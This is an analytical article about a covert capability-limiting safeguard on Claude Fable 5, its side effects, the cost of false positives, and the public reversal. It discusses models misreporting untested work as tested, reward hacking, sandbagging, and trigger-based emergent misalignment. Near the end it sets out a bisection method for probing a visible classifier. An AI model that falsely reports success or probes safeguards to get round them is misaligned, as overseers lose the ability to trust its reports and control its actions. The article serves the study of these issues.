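Most tests of side effects score a single finished answer. But models like Claude Fable 5 also reason at length before they answer, and as agents they can work on one task for hours, running code and acting on the results. A change too small to notice in one answer may do more damage during long reasoning or a long task.

### What Anthropic saw in its prototypes

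The most direct evidence is a short passage in the revised system card. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. These failures led to what the company calls apparent distress. Anthropic compares the behavior to "answer thrashing", a problem described in the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview.

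In answer thrashing, a model sets out to write one answer, writes a different one, recognizes the mistake, and tries again, often with the same result. For example, it might reason its way to 36, write 63, comment that this is wrong, and write 63 again. According to *Answer Thrashing*, a page of notes on the Mythos Preview card, this happens in an estimated 0.01 percent of transcripts, and about 70 percent less often in Mythos Preview than in Claude Opus 4.6.

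The notes also report scores from emotion probes, averaged over 40 examples. The scores for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" jumped when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it struggled and returned to normal when it recovered. The scores for "safe", "content" and "calm" did the opposite.

Anthropic does not explain why the prototypes had a similar effect. One possible explanation is that a steering vector can push the next token toward a mistake while directions perpendicular to the vector still carry the right answer. The model could then detect the mistake in its own text, but the vector would still be active while the model generates a correction.

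After seeing the problem, Anthropic tracked apparent distress with external markers and distress probes. The launched version did not increase apparent distress compared with the model without the safeguard.

The card gives no numbers for either finding, and it omits the tasks, the number of conversations and the method used in the prototypes. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the original card, which listed prompt modification and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (including adapters) as well as steering vectors. The reasoning failures may therefore not have come from steering vectors. The quoted passage also predicted "minimal behavioral impact" apart from weaker help with developing frontier models, but gave no measurements to support this.

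A general survey of the model's use would probably miss the safeguard's side effects. Before release, Anthropic measured the emotional tone of 40,000 conversations on each of two products. It expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, or about 12 conversations in 40,000. To protect privacy, the survey tool also hides any group of conversations below a minimum size. Measuring the side effects well requires a test that deliberately switches the safeguard on.

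### Two readings of "distress"

*Model Welfare*, another page of notes on the Mythos Preview card, gives two reasons to monitor distress in a model. The model may have experiences that matter morally, and distress may make it behave badly.

If models have experiences, a safeguard that repeatedly makes one fail at what it is trying to do could harm it. Because of this possibility, Anthropic gave Claude models internal documents on how the safeguard worked and then interviewed them about it. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic considered the central ones resolved by launch. Mythos 5 later preferred the fallback to the original design. It still had some concerns about the fallback, but the card does not list them.

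The interviews are weak evidence about what a model experiences, because training shapes what it writes about itself. Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its self-reports against evidence from its internal states.

On a purely functional reading, "distress" is a label for a pattern in the activations that appears when the model fails and influences what it does next. That influence matters even if the model feels nothing. *Section 5*, another set of notes on the Mythos Preview card, describes "functional emotions" as causes of behavior and mentions distress-driven reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended.

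The functional and welfare readings predict the same probe scores, so the scores cannot show which is correct. The difference matters if a provider finds a way to lower the distress signal without fixing the reasoning failures. The provider has only removed a useful warning sign if the functional reading is correct, but it may have reduced or hidden a harm if the welfare reading is correct.

Distress scores could also stay steady even if the launched version caused many failures. In Anthropic's survey of Claude's consumer app, the model's tone was negative in 2.1 percent of conversations, overwhelmingly because a task had failed, so a safeguard that makes the model fail more often should raise distress a little. If distress does not rise, the added failures may be rare or mild, or both the model and the user may have missed them. A safeguard can stay hidden only if the failures it causes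 go unrecognized, and those failures are also the most likely to hurt a customer flagged by mistake.

### How a small change grows

Suppose steering changes one token choice in 1,000. The chance of at least one change is 18 percent in a 200-token answer and 86 percent in a 2,000-token answer. After the first change, the model continues from a different text. Many changes are harmless, such as "large" instead of "big", but a different variable name or a wrong assumption can affect everything that follows.

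The change also persists in the model's stored context. Software saves some of each layer's results for earlier tokens so that the model can use them for every new token without recomputing them. If the provider stops steering halfway through an answer, the results stored from the first half still reflect the altered activations. Clearing the stored results and processing the text again without steering would remove the altered results, but the words written under steering would still be in the context.

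An agent carries changes further, because it saves files, runs programs and plans its next step from the results. What matters then is how often it makes a mistake and how well it recovers. Let p be the chance of a bad step after a good one, and q the chance of a bad step after a bad one. Over a long task, the share of bad steps settles at:

share of bad steps = p / (1 + p − q)

The table applies this to a hypothetical agent.

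| Effect of steering | p | q | Share of bad steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 50% | 3.8% |
| More first mistakes | 4% | 50% | 7.4% |
| Worse recovery | 2% | 80% | 9.1% |
| Both | 4% | 80% | 16.7% |

Doubling the rate of first mistakes (p) roughly doubles the share of bad steps. If the agent also recovers less often (a lower q), the share more than quadruples. A test made of short, separate questions measures something close to p but gives no information about q.

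Long tasks also give the trigger more chances to fire. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a set of 89 coding tasks that a model carries out through a command line. In 20.9 percent of Fable 5's attempts, a safeguard fired and the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task. Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent on average, Fable 5 scored 84.3 and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7.

Fable 5 lost 3.7 points, whereas it would have lost about 1.1 if Opus 4.8 had scored its usual 5.3 points lower on a fifth of the attempts. Chance could account for much of the difference, and Opus 4.8 may be especially weak on the flagged tasks. A model may also do worse when it takes over a half-finished task than when it starts the task itself. Steering avoids the handover, but a model weakened halfway through a task also has to continue from a plan it made at full strength.

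### Coherence over several turns

Few steering studies follow a conversation beyond one answer. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) did so in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, using Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B, which are much larger than the models in most steering experiments. They used a system prompt to make each model dishonest or dismissive, then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering.

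They compared fixed steering, which adds the same vector to every token, with two methods that change only some tokens. For each token, both selective methods measure how far the activation extends along the steering direction. Call that number ρ. If ρ is above a threshold m, the activation stays as it is. If it is below, one method moves it to a target value s, and the other reflects it across the threshold:

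target method: ρ' = s

mirror method, at full strength: ρ' = 2m − ρ

With the threshold m at 0.5 and s at 3, a token at −1 moves to 3 under the target method and to 2 under the mirror method. A token at 0.4, just below the threshold, moves to 3 under the target method but only to 0.6 under the mirror method. A token at 1 does not move under either method.

A judge model scored honesty, compassion and coherence from 0 to 100. In single answers from Llama, the three methods looked similar. At their best layers, they raised honesty to 62–77 with coherence of 87–89, and compassion to 71–78 with coherence of 87–95. Coherence was high partly because the researchers chose settings that kept at least 90 percent of the coherence of a well-behaved, unsteered model. Outside those settings, when the researchers used fixed steering toward compassion at high strength, coherence collapsed beyond layer 30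 of the model's 80 layers.

The methods differed more in longer conversations. In the honesty test, a second copy of the model asked the steered model about a different part of a concealed failure on each of five turns. In the compassion test, the second copy played a distressed person for ten turns. The researchers counted sentences that closely matched one from an earlier turn and four-word sequences that had already appeared. Fixed steering made the models repeat themselves heavily, both within and across turns. The selective methods caused much less repetition and still produced honesty or compassion.

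Fixed steering also reduced general capabilities the most. The mirror method preserved them best. The target method did nearly as well and lost capability only when it steered Llama toward honesty.

A provider that tests only single answers could therefore approve a vector that makes long conversations repetitive. The coherence score would not reveal technical errors either, because it covers only fluency, structure and grammar.

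The selective methods may help a capability safeguard less than they helped in Herbster and colleagues' experiments, which did not test steering against a skill. These methods leave a token unchanged if it already has the desired trait. A provider suppressing engineering skill would want to change the tokens that show competence, which could be most of the tokens in a good answer to a technical request. Selective steering would then spare little more than fixed steering does.

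### Noticing and recovering

A model that corrects for the steering weakens the safeguard, and one that tries and fails may produce something like answer thrashing, where it switches back and forth between answers. How often either happens depends partly on whether the model can detect the steering.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) added a vector for a concept to Claude's activations and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. A vector that was too weak usually went undetected, and one that was too strong could overwhelm the answer. The model knew that an injection was possible and was asked about it directly. Neither is true when a customer asks for training code, so the model may detect steering less often in that case.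 A vector for clumsy engineering may also be harder to name than one for a single word.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes models that can recover from steering while the vector is still on. They break off an answer that steering has pushed off topic, say that it is wrong, and start again. Llama 3.3 70B did this more often than smaller models, and more often still when prompted to monitor its own work.

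A model can recover more easily when steering makes its text obviously irrelevant. Code that runs but wastes half the chips is harder for the model to detect as a problem, unless it measures the speed. An agent with good tests could therefore recover much of the ability that steering removes, but a model answering in a single message could not. If larger models do resist steering more, experiments on small models will overstate how well a vector suppresses a skill in a commercial model, and they won't show the false starts that a customer might see.

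### Whether weaker answers lead to broader dishonesty

A hidden safeguard makes a model's behavior resemble sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than it can. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* compares this to scheming, in which a model appears to help while pursuing another goal, but points out that Anthropic made the model underperform and that nothing has gone wrong with the model's own alignment. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research organization Forethought, argues that the safeguard plausibly conflicted with the behavior Anthropic had set out for Claude, and that training a model to behave well cannot guarantee how it behaves once a provider alters it in use.

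Whether steering also changes the model's dispositions has to be tested separately. If a customer asks a steered model whether its code is the best it can do, the model may incorrectly answer yes because it has not detected the steering. This error is not evidence that the model has become more willing to deceive.

Steering can increase a model's false reports without making it less honest, if it causes the model to fail more often. Anthropic found cases in which Mythos 5, without the safeguard, reported that it had tested work end to end when it had not. Suppose a model fails at 100 of every 1,000 tasks and reports success on a fifth of those failures, or 20 tasks. If steering raises the failures to 300 and the model still misreports a fifth of them, the false reports rise to 60. A provider would have to compare the share of failures the model misreports with the safeguard on and off to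 tell whether its honesty had changed.

The best-known reason to expect a broader change is emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. When the researchers trained a model to write flawed code only after a trigger phrase, the broader misalignment also appeared only after that phrase.

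That version closely resembles an adapter that a provider trains on bad engineering answers and switches on for flagged requests. Testing the model with the adapter off would not reveal any misalignment it causes. But the analogy depends on what the training examples imply about the model's intentions. In a control experiment, the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and training on the same code did not make the model broadly misaligned. An adapter trained on honest but mediocre answers may therefore be much safer than one trained on answers with concealed faults.

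The analogy is weaker for steering vectors, because adding a vector does not train the model. A vector can still have the same effect if it points the wrong way. Herbster and colleagues cite work by Soligo and others (2025) in which a single direction could both produce emergent misalignment and remove it. Herbster and colleagues also built an honesty vector from examples of models admitting or hiding mistakes. It raised honesty on a standard test, reduced deception in a social game played by several models, and restored honesty in a model with emergent misalignment. A vector for bad engineering that overlapped with the opposite direction might lower honesty just as broadly, especially if the provider built it from answers with concealed faults.

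In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) offer a way to look for such overlap. They built vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination in two small open models. When they fine-tuned the models, shifts in activations along these vectors predicted how strongly the traits appeared afterwards. Some training sets containing only mistakes in subjects such as mathematics also increased these traits. A provider could measure how far its own adapter or steering vector moves activations along the same directions.

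This check would work better for an adapter, because the predictions came from fine-tuned models. For steering vectors, similarity to a persona vector could be as poor a guide as similarity to the refusal vector was in Ong and colleagues' experiments.

When Anthropic steered Mythos 5, the model behind Fable 5, against awareness that it was being graded, the model's communication patterns in coding environments changed. Anthropic did this to study evaluations rather than to weaken a skill.

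Anthropic considered how its safeguard might affect alignment. The changelog describes a footnote in the first version of the system card on "the alignment properties of models with a prior version of these safeguards", but does not quote it. The footnote was in the section on whether Claude might undermine research at other AI companies, whose work the safeguard was also meant to limit. Anthropic removed it as no longer relevant once flagged requests went to Opus 4.8.

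The revised section treats Fable 5's conduct as a mixture of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's, and Anthropic had assessed both models. But neither assessment covers how Mythos 5 behaves while the steering vector is on.

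## What a false positive costs, and how the cost spreads

When the trigger flags a legitimate request, the customer gets a worse answer with no safety benefit. The total harm depends on how many flags are wrong, which the published figures for Claude Fable 5 do not show, and on how often the wrong ones affect the same people.

### One flag rate, two triggers

Anthropic estimated that its hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. That figure includes both correct and incorrect flags, so it reveals little about how many are incorrect. Two hypothetical triggers illustrate this. Each processes 10 million requests and catches 90 percent of the restricted ones.

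| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted requests | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| False-positive rate | 0.02% | 0.002% |
| True positives | 900 | 2,700 |
| False positives | about 2,000 | about 200 |
| All flags | about 2,900 | about 2,900 |
| Flag precision | 31% | 93% |

Both cases have a flag rate of 0.029 percent, but steering weakens ten times as many legitimate answers in case A. Anthropic's developer account promised "very few false positives" from hidden safeguards but gave no number (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). That phrase could describe either case, since even case A has only one false positive per 5,000 legitimate requests.

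Precision also depends on what the provider counts as a mistake. In the September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block". Under that definition, harmless requests inside the safety margin would not count as false positives, because the company blocks them on purpose. A month earlier, however, in its post on biology safeguards, Anthropic counted low-risk requests in the margin as false positives.

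The definition of a false positive can turn case A into case B. Suppose 1,800 of the 2,000 legitimate requests flagged in case A lie inside a deliberate safety margin. Under the narrower definition, the provider has 2,700 correct flags and 200 mistakes. It can then report a precision of 93 percent, even though the same 2,000 customers still get weakened answers.

### Concentration

A share of traffic is also easy to mistake for a share of people. The developer Jonathon Ready took the 0.03 percent as a share of developers in Ready (2026), *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The original system card, quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), expected the affected traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. For those organizations, the flag rate could be very high:

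share of the group's requests flagged = 0.03% of all traffic / 0.1% of all traffic = 30%

This calculation assumes that every flag falls on the group, that the group makes up 0.1 percent of organizations, and that its members send average traffic. If a fifth of the flags fall on other organizations, the share drops to 24 percent. Companies that train models probably use Claude more than most, and if they send ten times the average traffic, the share is 3 percent. If the group is half as large, the share is 60 percent.

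The group could be mostly companies building rival models, or it could include many university laboratories. If 30 percent of its requests are flagged, then at case A's precision of 31 percent, about 21 percent of all its requests are legitimate but get a weakened answer. At case B's precision, the figure is about 2 percent.

Nobody has published a breakdown of who the hidden safeguard affected. Results from the visible safeguards on the same model show that a low average rate can hide a much higher rate for one kind of request. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested Fable 5 from June 9 to 12, 2026, on 500 questions from a public set of health searches. The model handed 243 of them, or 48.6 percent, to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had reported such fallbacks in fewer than 5 percent of sessions across all uses.

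The fallback rate also varied within medicine. Fallback occurred on 32 of 36 questions about cancer and 23 of 29 about reproduction and pregnancy, but on only 5 of 19 about mental health. Of the 54 questions containing the word "cured", 47 fell back. A question on whether low blood pressure causes blue lips fell back, while the same question about high blood pressure got a full answer. Someone with cancer who asks several questions about survival would therefore trigger the safeguard repeatedly, while most users would never notice it.

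The two overall rates are not directly comparable because one is per question and the other is per session. No one independently confirmed that each of the questions Adiniaev and colleagues used was harmless. They took the first 500 in alphabetical order, though reweighting the results to match the full set barely changed the overall rate. Their results describe the broad biology trigger in use that June. A trigger for AI development would affect different people, and Anthropic intended it to be much narrower.

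The rates were still uneven in later versions. When the testing company Vals AI ran Fable 5.1 with fallback enabled, another model helped with 23 of 267 attempts on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 195 of 262 on SRE Bench (Vals AI, *Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026).

### Repetition

An agent can send a hundred requests to finish one job. If the trigger has a 1 percent chance of wrongly flagging each request, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong flag is:

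1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

A false positive rate of 1 percent is 50 times the average in case A, where the same calculation gives only 2 percent. But a trigger can easily have a 1 percent false positive rate on legitimate work close to the restricted subject.

Wrong flags within a job are rarely independent, because the job's steps share files, vocabulary and much of their input. Correlated wrong flags are concentrated in fewer jobs than independent ones would be at the same average rate. The table compares three hypothetical patterns that all average one wrong flag per 100 steps.

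| Pattern of errors | Jobs with a wrong flag | Altered steps in each of those jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Every step of every job has a 1% chance | 63% | 1.6 |
| A tenth of jobs have a 10% chance at each step | 10% | 10 |
| One job in 100 triggers a flag at every step | 1% | 100 |

A customer in the last row might conclude that the model is bad at their whole field. Trying again doesn't help, because the retry contains whatever caused the first flag.

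Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported a pattern close to the last row. In The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* (2026), he says Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of essentially every session in the coding tool Claude Code, even after a greeting. A greeting contains no biology, so the cause was probably something else the sessions had in common, such as stored context.

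Some providers deliberately add to the correlation. OpenAI's coding tool Codex can respond to repeated flags by rerouting every request from an account, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026). The restriction lasts until the user resolves the flags through an access program or OpenAI lifts it. A few early false positives can therefore affect a user's unrelated work.

Keeping the flag on for the rest of a job has a similar effect. Suppose each step in a 100-step job independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrongly flagged. Steering then alters an average of one step if the flag resets after each step, and 37 steps if the first flag stays on until the job ends.

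### Downstream use

People often use answers that someone else requested. For example, a graduate student may ask for a training script that 30 classmates then copy. If the trigger wrongly flags the student's request, the provider counts one altered answer, but 31 people run the weakened code. Their copies stay weak even after the provider fixes the trigger.

Experiments can spread the damage further, because weakened code can make a good idea look bad. Suppose a research group tests 100 ideas, 20 of which work. With sound code, the group identifies 90 percent of the good ideas and misses two. If weakened code lowers that rate to 60 percent, the group misses eight. It may publish these negative results, which would give other researchers a reason not to try those ideas.

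Published test scores can also mislead people who never use the model. The education company DeepLearning.AI explains in *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* (2026) that even with visible fallback, evaluators had to search Claude Code's logs to find out which model had answered. That check would not detect hidden steering, because the model stays the same. Vals AI's RSI Index has five tasks in autonomous research on language models, a subject close to the one the original safeguard restricted. Fable 5.1 led the index in September 2026 with 35 percent. If hidden steering had lowered that score, anyone using it to compare models would have underestimated what the unsteered model could do.

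These examples are hypothetical, and nobody has traced a weakened answer from the Fable 5 safeguard into later work. A visible notice would at least let the first user check the code or warn others before passing it on.

### Refusal, fallback or a weaker answer

A wrongly flagged customer who receives a refusal gets no help, but knows it at once. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face was investigating a break-in to its systems when its usual cloud model refused the forensic work. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) says that switching to the open model GLM-5.2 delayed the company's response. Hugging Face's business includes hosting such models, and Bianco points out that most organizations could not switch so quickly.

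Refusals can also interrupt work that doesn't involve the restricted subject. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a test by the website seconds0, Claude Code returned each block as an error, and one such error in a subagent can halt the session that started the subagent. A safeguard that fires during an answer can leave a partial answer on the screen. Adiniaev and colleagues saw 21 health answers stop midway, which they considered more worrying than an immediate fallback because the reader may miss the qualification that usually follows.

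Fallback usually costs much less. In the Terminal-Bench 2.1 results that Anthropic reported, Fable 5 fell back on 20.9 percent of its attempts and scored 3.7 points below Mythos 5's 88.0 percent. If those fallbacks caused the entire loss, the average cost per affected attempt was:

3.7 / 0.209 = about 18 points

If the flagged tasks were of ordinary difficulty, about 70 percent of the attempts that fell back succeeded. If Fable 5 had refused those attempts instead, it would have scored about 88.0 × 0.791 = 69.6 percent. Refusal would have lowered the score by 18.4 points, five times as much as fallback did.

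The 18 points are a rough estimate. Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard lists margins of error of 2.0 points for Fable 5 and 2.5 for Opus 4.8, both running in Claude Code, so a loss of 3.7 points could be partly chance. Vals AI's results for Fable 5.1 also show a lower success rate on fallback-assisted attempts, though they involve a newer model and newer fallbacks. Counting those attempts as failures lowered Fable 5.1's Terminal-Bench score from 85.02 to 79.03 percent. That works out to 16 successes in 23 assisted attempts, or 70 percent, compared with 86 percent in the rest.

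The gap between fallback and refusal is much larger when the trigger fires often. Fable 5 scored 93.18 percent on GPQA Diamond's science questions when Opus 4.8 could answer the flagged ones, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. It scored 55.56 percent when Vals AI counted refusals as failures.

There is no comparable measurement for steering, but its purpose limits how mild its effects can be. If steering is to protect a capability as well as fallback does, the steered model must be no better at the restricted task than the fallback model. A customer whose legitimate task depends on the same skill is then at least as badly off as with fallback.

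Steering could still be better than fallback for a customer whose flagged request is unrelated to what the trigger is meant to catch. If the vector weakens only the model's ability to design large training runs, a wrongly flagged spreadsheet question would be answered by the stronger model at nearly full ability, while fallback would send it to a weaker model. This advantage depends on effects that narrow, which steering experiments have often failed to show.

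Hidden weakening has the further cost of wasted time. In a simplified example, a task takes 10 hours by hand and checking the model's answer takes one. If the answer is wrong, the customer first looks for the fault and then does the task by hand. A notice leads the customer to suspect the model early, so the search takes two hours instead of eight. With p as the chance of a correct answer and D as the hours spent searching:

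expected hours = 1 + (1 − p)·(D + 10)

| What the customer gets | Chance of a correct answer | Hours of searching after a failure | Expected hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 88% | 2 | 2.4 |
| Visible fallback | 70% | 2 | 4.6 |
| Hidden weakening, mild | 70% | 8 | 6.4 |
| Hidden weakening, strong | 50% | 8 | 10.0 |
| Refusal | none | none | 10.0 |

Strong hidden weakening costs this customer as much as having no model at all. The real cost could be higher, since the example assumes that the customer notices every failure. Only a customer who knows about the flag has a reason to try another company's model. If that model will do the work, refusal could cost less than the table shows. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, answered 218 of the 243 health questions that Fable 5 handed over.

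When Anthropic abandoned its hidden safeguard, it warned that visible safeguards may produce more false positives. In the example, each wrongly flagged customer loses 2.2 extra hours under visible fallback, or 7.6 under strong hidden weakening. Visible fallback could therefore make about three and a half times as many mistakes before legitimate customers lost more time overall than under hidden weakening.

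Customers can also contest a flag they can see, but the hidden safeguard gave them no way to do so. With visible flags, users of Anthropic's apps can turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged message pauses the conversation and they can edit the message and try again. Developers who use Fable 5 through the API receive a refusal category and can choose whether to fall back.

### What users reported

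The documented false positives involve Fable 5's visible safeguards. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* (2026) says a reporter asked the model "What is protein?" and got a visible downgrade, though the question later received a normal answer. Famulare's report also concerned fallback, and although Famulare called the switch silent, Claude Code recorded it as an event. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators found that safeguards interrupted about 35 percent of the tasks, which Opus 4.8 then took over.

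Complaints about the hidden safeguard were different. Ready runs a small travel app and had trained its reranker, a model that reorders search results. Many ordinary software companies do this work, but Ready could not tell whether Anthropic would count it as frontier development. After a bad answer, Ready would not know whether the model had made a mistake, the problem had no solution, or a safeguard had been triggered.

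In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that the model would become less capable when used to develop AI for diseases such as Alzheimer's. Neither identified an answer that the safeguard had weakened. Lambert was less critical of the visible filters. In his newsletter's *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* (Interconnects, 2026), he calls them potentially frustrating but accepts Anthropic's right to use them.

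Users can uncover a hidden fallback. In February 2026, a paying user of OpenAI's Codex noticed that the tool had become slower and felt different, turned on detailed logs, and found GPT-5.2 answering in place of GPT-5.3-Codex, as described in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). OpenAI planned to add notices of such rerouting, according to a statement quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026).

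That method would not have worked against steering in Fable 5, because the log would have shown the model the customer had asked for. The hidden safeguard was also in use for only a few days. The lack of confirmed victims is therefore weak evidence that it made few mistakes. A customer with one bad answer could not have told a wrong flag from an ordinary error, and only Anthropic had the records to check.

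## The Claude Fable 5 safeguard and the argument over hiding it

Anthropic hid its safeguard partly because it expected a hidden one to flag fewer legitimate requests than a visible one. Researchers and developers objected so strongly that the company stopped hiding it a day after launch, though it kept the restriction.

### From launch to reversal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It explained in its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer queries on some topics. A passage quoted in Interconnects listed these topics as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Fable's output). Anthropic promised to tell users every time Opus 4.8 answered.

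Understanding AI reported that the fourth restriction was on page 13 of the system card. It covered "frontier LLM development", such as pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model), infrastructure for spreading training over many chips, and the design of chips for machine learning. According to the passage that Ready publicized, Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness on these requests "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Fable 5 would not hand the requests to another model, and the user would not be notified.

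Some coverage did not clearly distinguish weakening a model from replacing it. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the original safeguard as a silent switch to a less capable model, but the card had ruled out such a switch.

On June 10 Anthropic told reporters that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. It said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, starting that week. On June 11 it published a revised system card.

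| | Card of June 9 | Card revised on June 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged request in Anthropic's apps | Weakened answer from Fable 5 | Answer from Opus 4.8 |
| Flagged request through the API | Weakened answer from Fable 5 | Refusal, unless the developer has set up a fallback |
| Notice | None | Name of the answering model, or a reason for the refusal |
| Work expected to be unaffected | The vast majority of coding | The vast majority of AI development or research |
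| Estimated reach | 0.03% of traffic, fewer than 0.1% of organizations | No estimate |

The revised promise about unaffected work is harder to keep. AI research is a small part of all coding, so a safeguard could disrupt most AI research and still leave the vast majority of coding unaffected.

### What Anthropic did not publish

Anthropic never disclosed which method it used. The words "such as" leave open a combination of the three methods, or something else. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning usually means an adapter, and prompt modification means software changes the text the model receives, for example by adding an instruction to keep the answer general.

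If Anthropic used prompt modification alone, most research on steering vectors has little bearing on the safeguard's side effects. The company would have had a reason to choose this method, since written instructions controlled models better than steering vectors did in the AxBench comparison. But a model can repeat its instructions to a customer who asks, a drawback that vectors and adapters avoid because they add no text to the prompt.

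Anthropic also published no measurements of how much worse the flagged answers were, how many flags were wrong, or how many requests the safeguard altered before the change, so outsiders cannot check whether the safeguard did what Anthropic wanted or was as narrow as the company claimed.

### The safeguard since June

The Fable line has since had two upgrades. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that government directives also forced Anthropic to pull Fable and Mythos models. The restriction on AI development remained after the first upgrade. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for Fable 5 and 5.1, still lists a narrow set of such tasks among the requests that visibly fall back. It names training infrastructure, chip design, and the development of kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on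 a chip, for "certain non-standard chips".

The system card for Fable 5.1 gives the restriction much less prominence. Its summary and introduction name biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted areas, and its table of contents has no section on frontier AI development. The details are in Anthropic's developer documentation, where *Refusals and fallback* gives these refusals their own category, "frontier_llm", and warns that harmless machine learning work can also trigger them. When another model takes over, the response names that model and marks the point where it started.

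It is less clear what applies to Fable 5.2, released on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) highlights cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Mowshowitz's review of the system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), says the only difference between the models is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in those two areas. Neither description rules out a classifier for AI development that runs on both models. The developer documentation on refusals covers Fable 5 and 5.1 but does not name 5.2.

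The documentation also contains a rare statement about errors. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, including those for frontier AI development, because it measures "low volumes of false positives" in these categories. Its help page describes them as the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. A low volume differs from a low rate, and with either, mistakes could still be frequent for one group, such as university laboratories.

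### Reasons for the restriction

The dispute over hiding the safeguard overlapped with a dispute over whether Anthropic should restrict this work at all. The company has given three reasons for restricting it.

In the system card, Anthropic cites the concern in its February 2026 risk report about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, but adds that it is uncertain how severe this risk is. A second reason is that Anthropic's terms prohibit customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and a classifier also restricts the people most willing to ignore those terms. The third reason, given to Quiroz-Gutierrez on the day of the reversal, is national security. The United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs on them, and Anthropic does not want Claude to help adversaries optimize their own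 chips. This would explain why the help page specifically mentions kernels for non-standard chips.

Each reason implies a different set of false positives. Suppose a careful European company is training a model to compete with Claude. It breaks the contract, but it poses little of the risk described in the safety argument and is not an adversary of the United States. Flagging its request is correct under the contract reason and arguably a mistake under the other two. Nobody can interpret a claim of "very few false positives" without knowing which reason defined the classifier's training examples.

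Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, argued that Anthropic had the restriction backwards. He said that if the laboratory with the best model agreed not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could, others could catch up but the frontier would not advance. His objection is strong if the aim is to slow AI development as a whole, because Anthropic exempts itself, but weaker if the aim is to avoid helping less careful developers or foreign chip makers. Goldman reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, told followers that the secrecy strengthened the argument that laboratories use safety as an excuse for monopolistic behavior.

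Other critics separated the two disputes. Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects on launch day, asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, as it did for biology. Anthropic adopted this approach the next day. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred the company to drop the whole category.

### Anthropic's case for hiding the safeguard

Anthropic's developer account explained the original choice in a few sentences, which Willison quotes. Written out as an argument, they amount to this:

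1. People who want to get around a visible safeguard can probe it.
2. A safeguard that people probe has to be broader to keep working.
3. A broader safeguard flags more legitimate requests.
4. A hidden safeguard therefore does less harm to legitimate users.

The first premise holds for visible safeguards. Suppose one line in a 1,000-line file triggers the classifier. An attacker can submit half the file, see whether a notice appears, and keep whichever half still triggers it. Ten rounds are enough to find the line, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A real classifier uses the context around a line, so the search would be messier, but the attacker still learns from each notice, with certainty and without extra work, that the submission triggered the classifier.

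Anthropic now bills for refusals on AI development to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguard. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a refused request of 5,000 tokens costs 5 cents. Ten test requests of that size would cost 50 cents, which would hardly deter someone who needs only ten, but a million would cost $50,000. Customers whose requests are wrongly flagged pay the same charge, and if they use a fallback model, they pay for its answer too.

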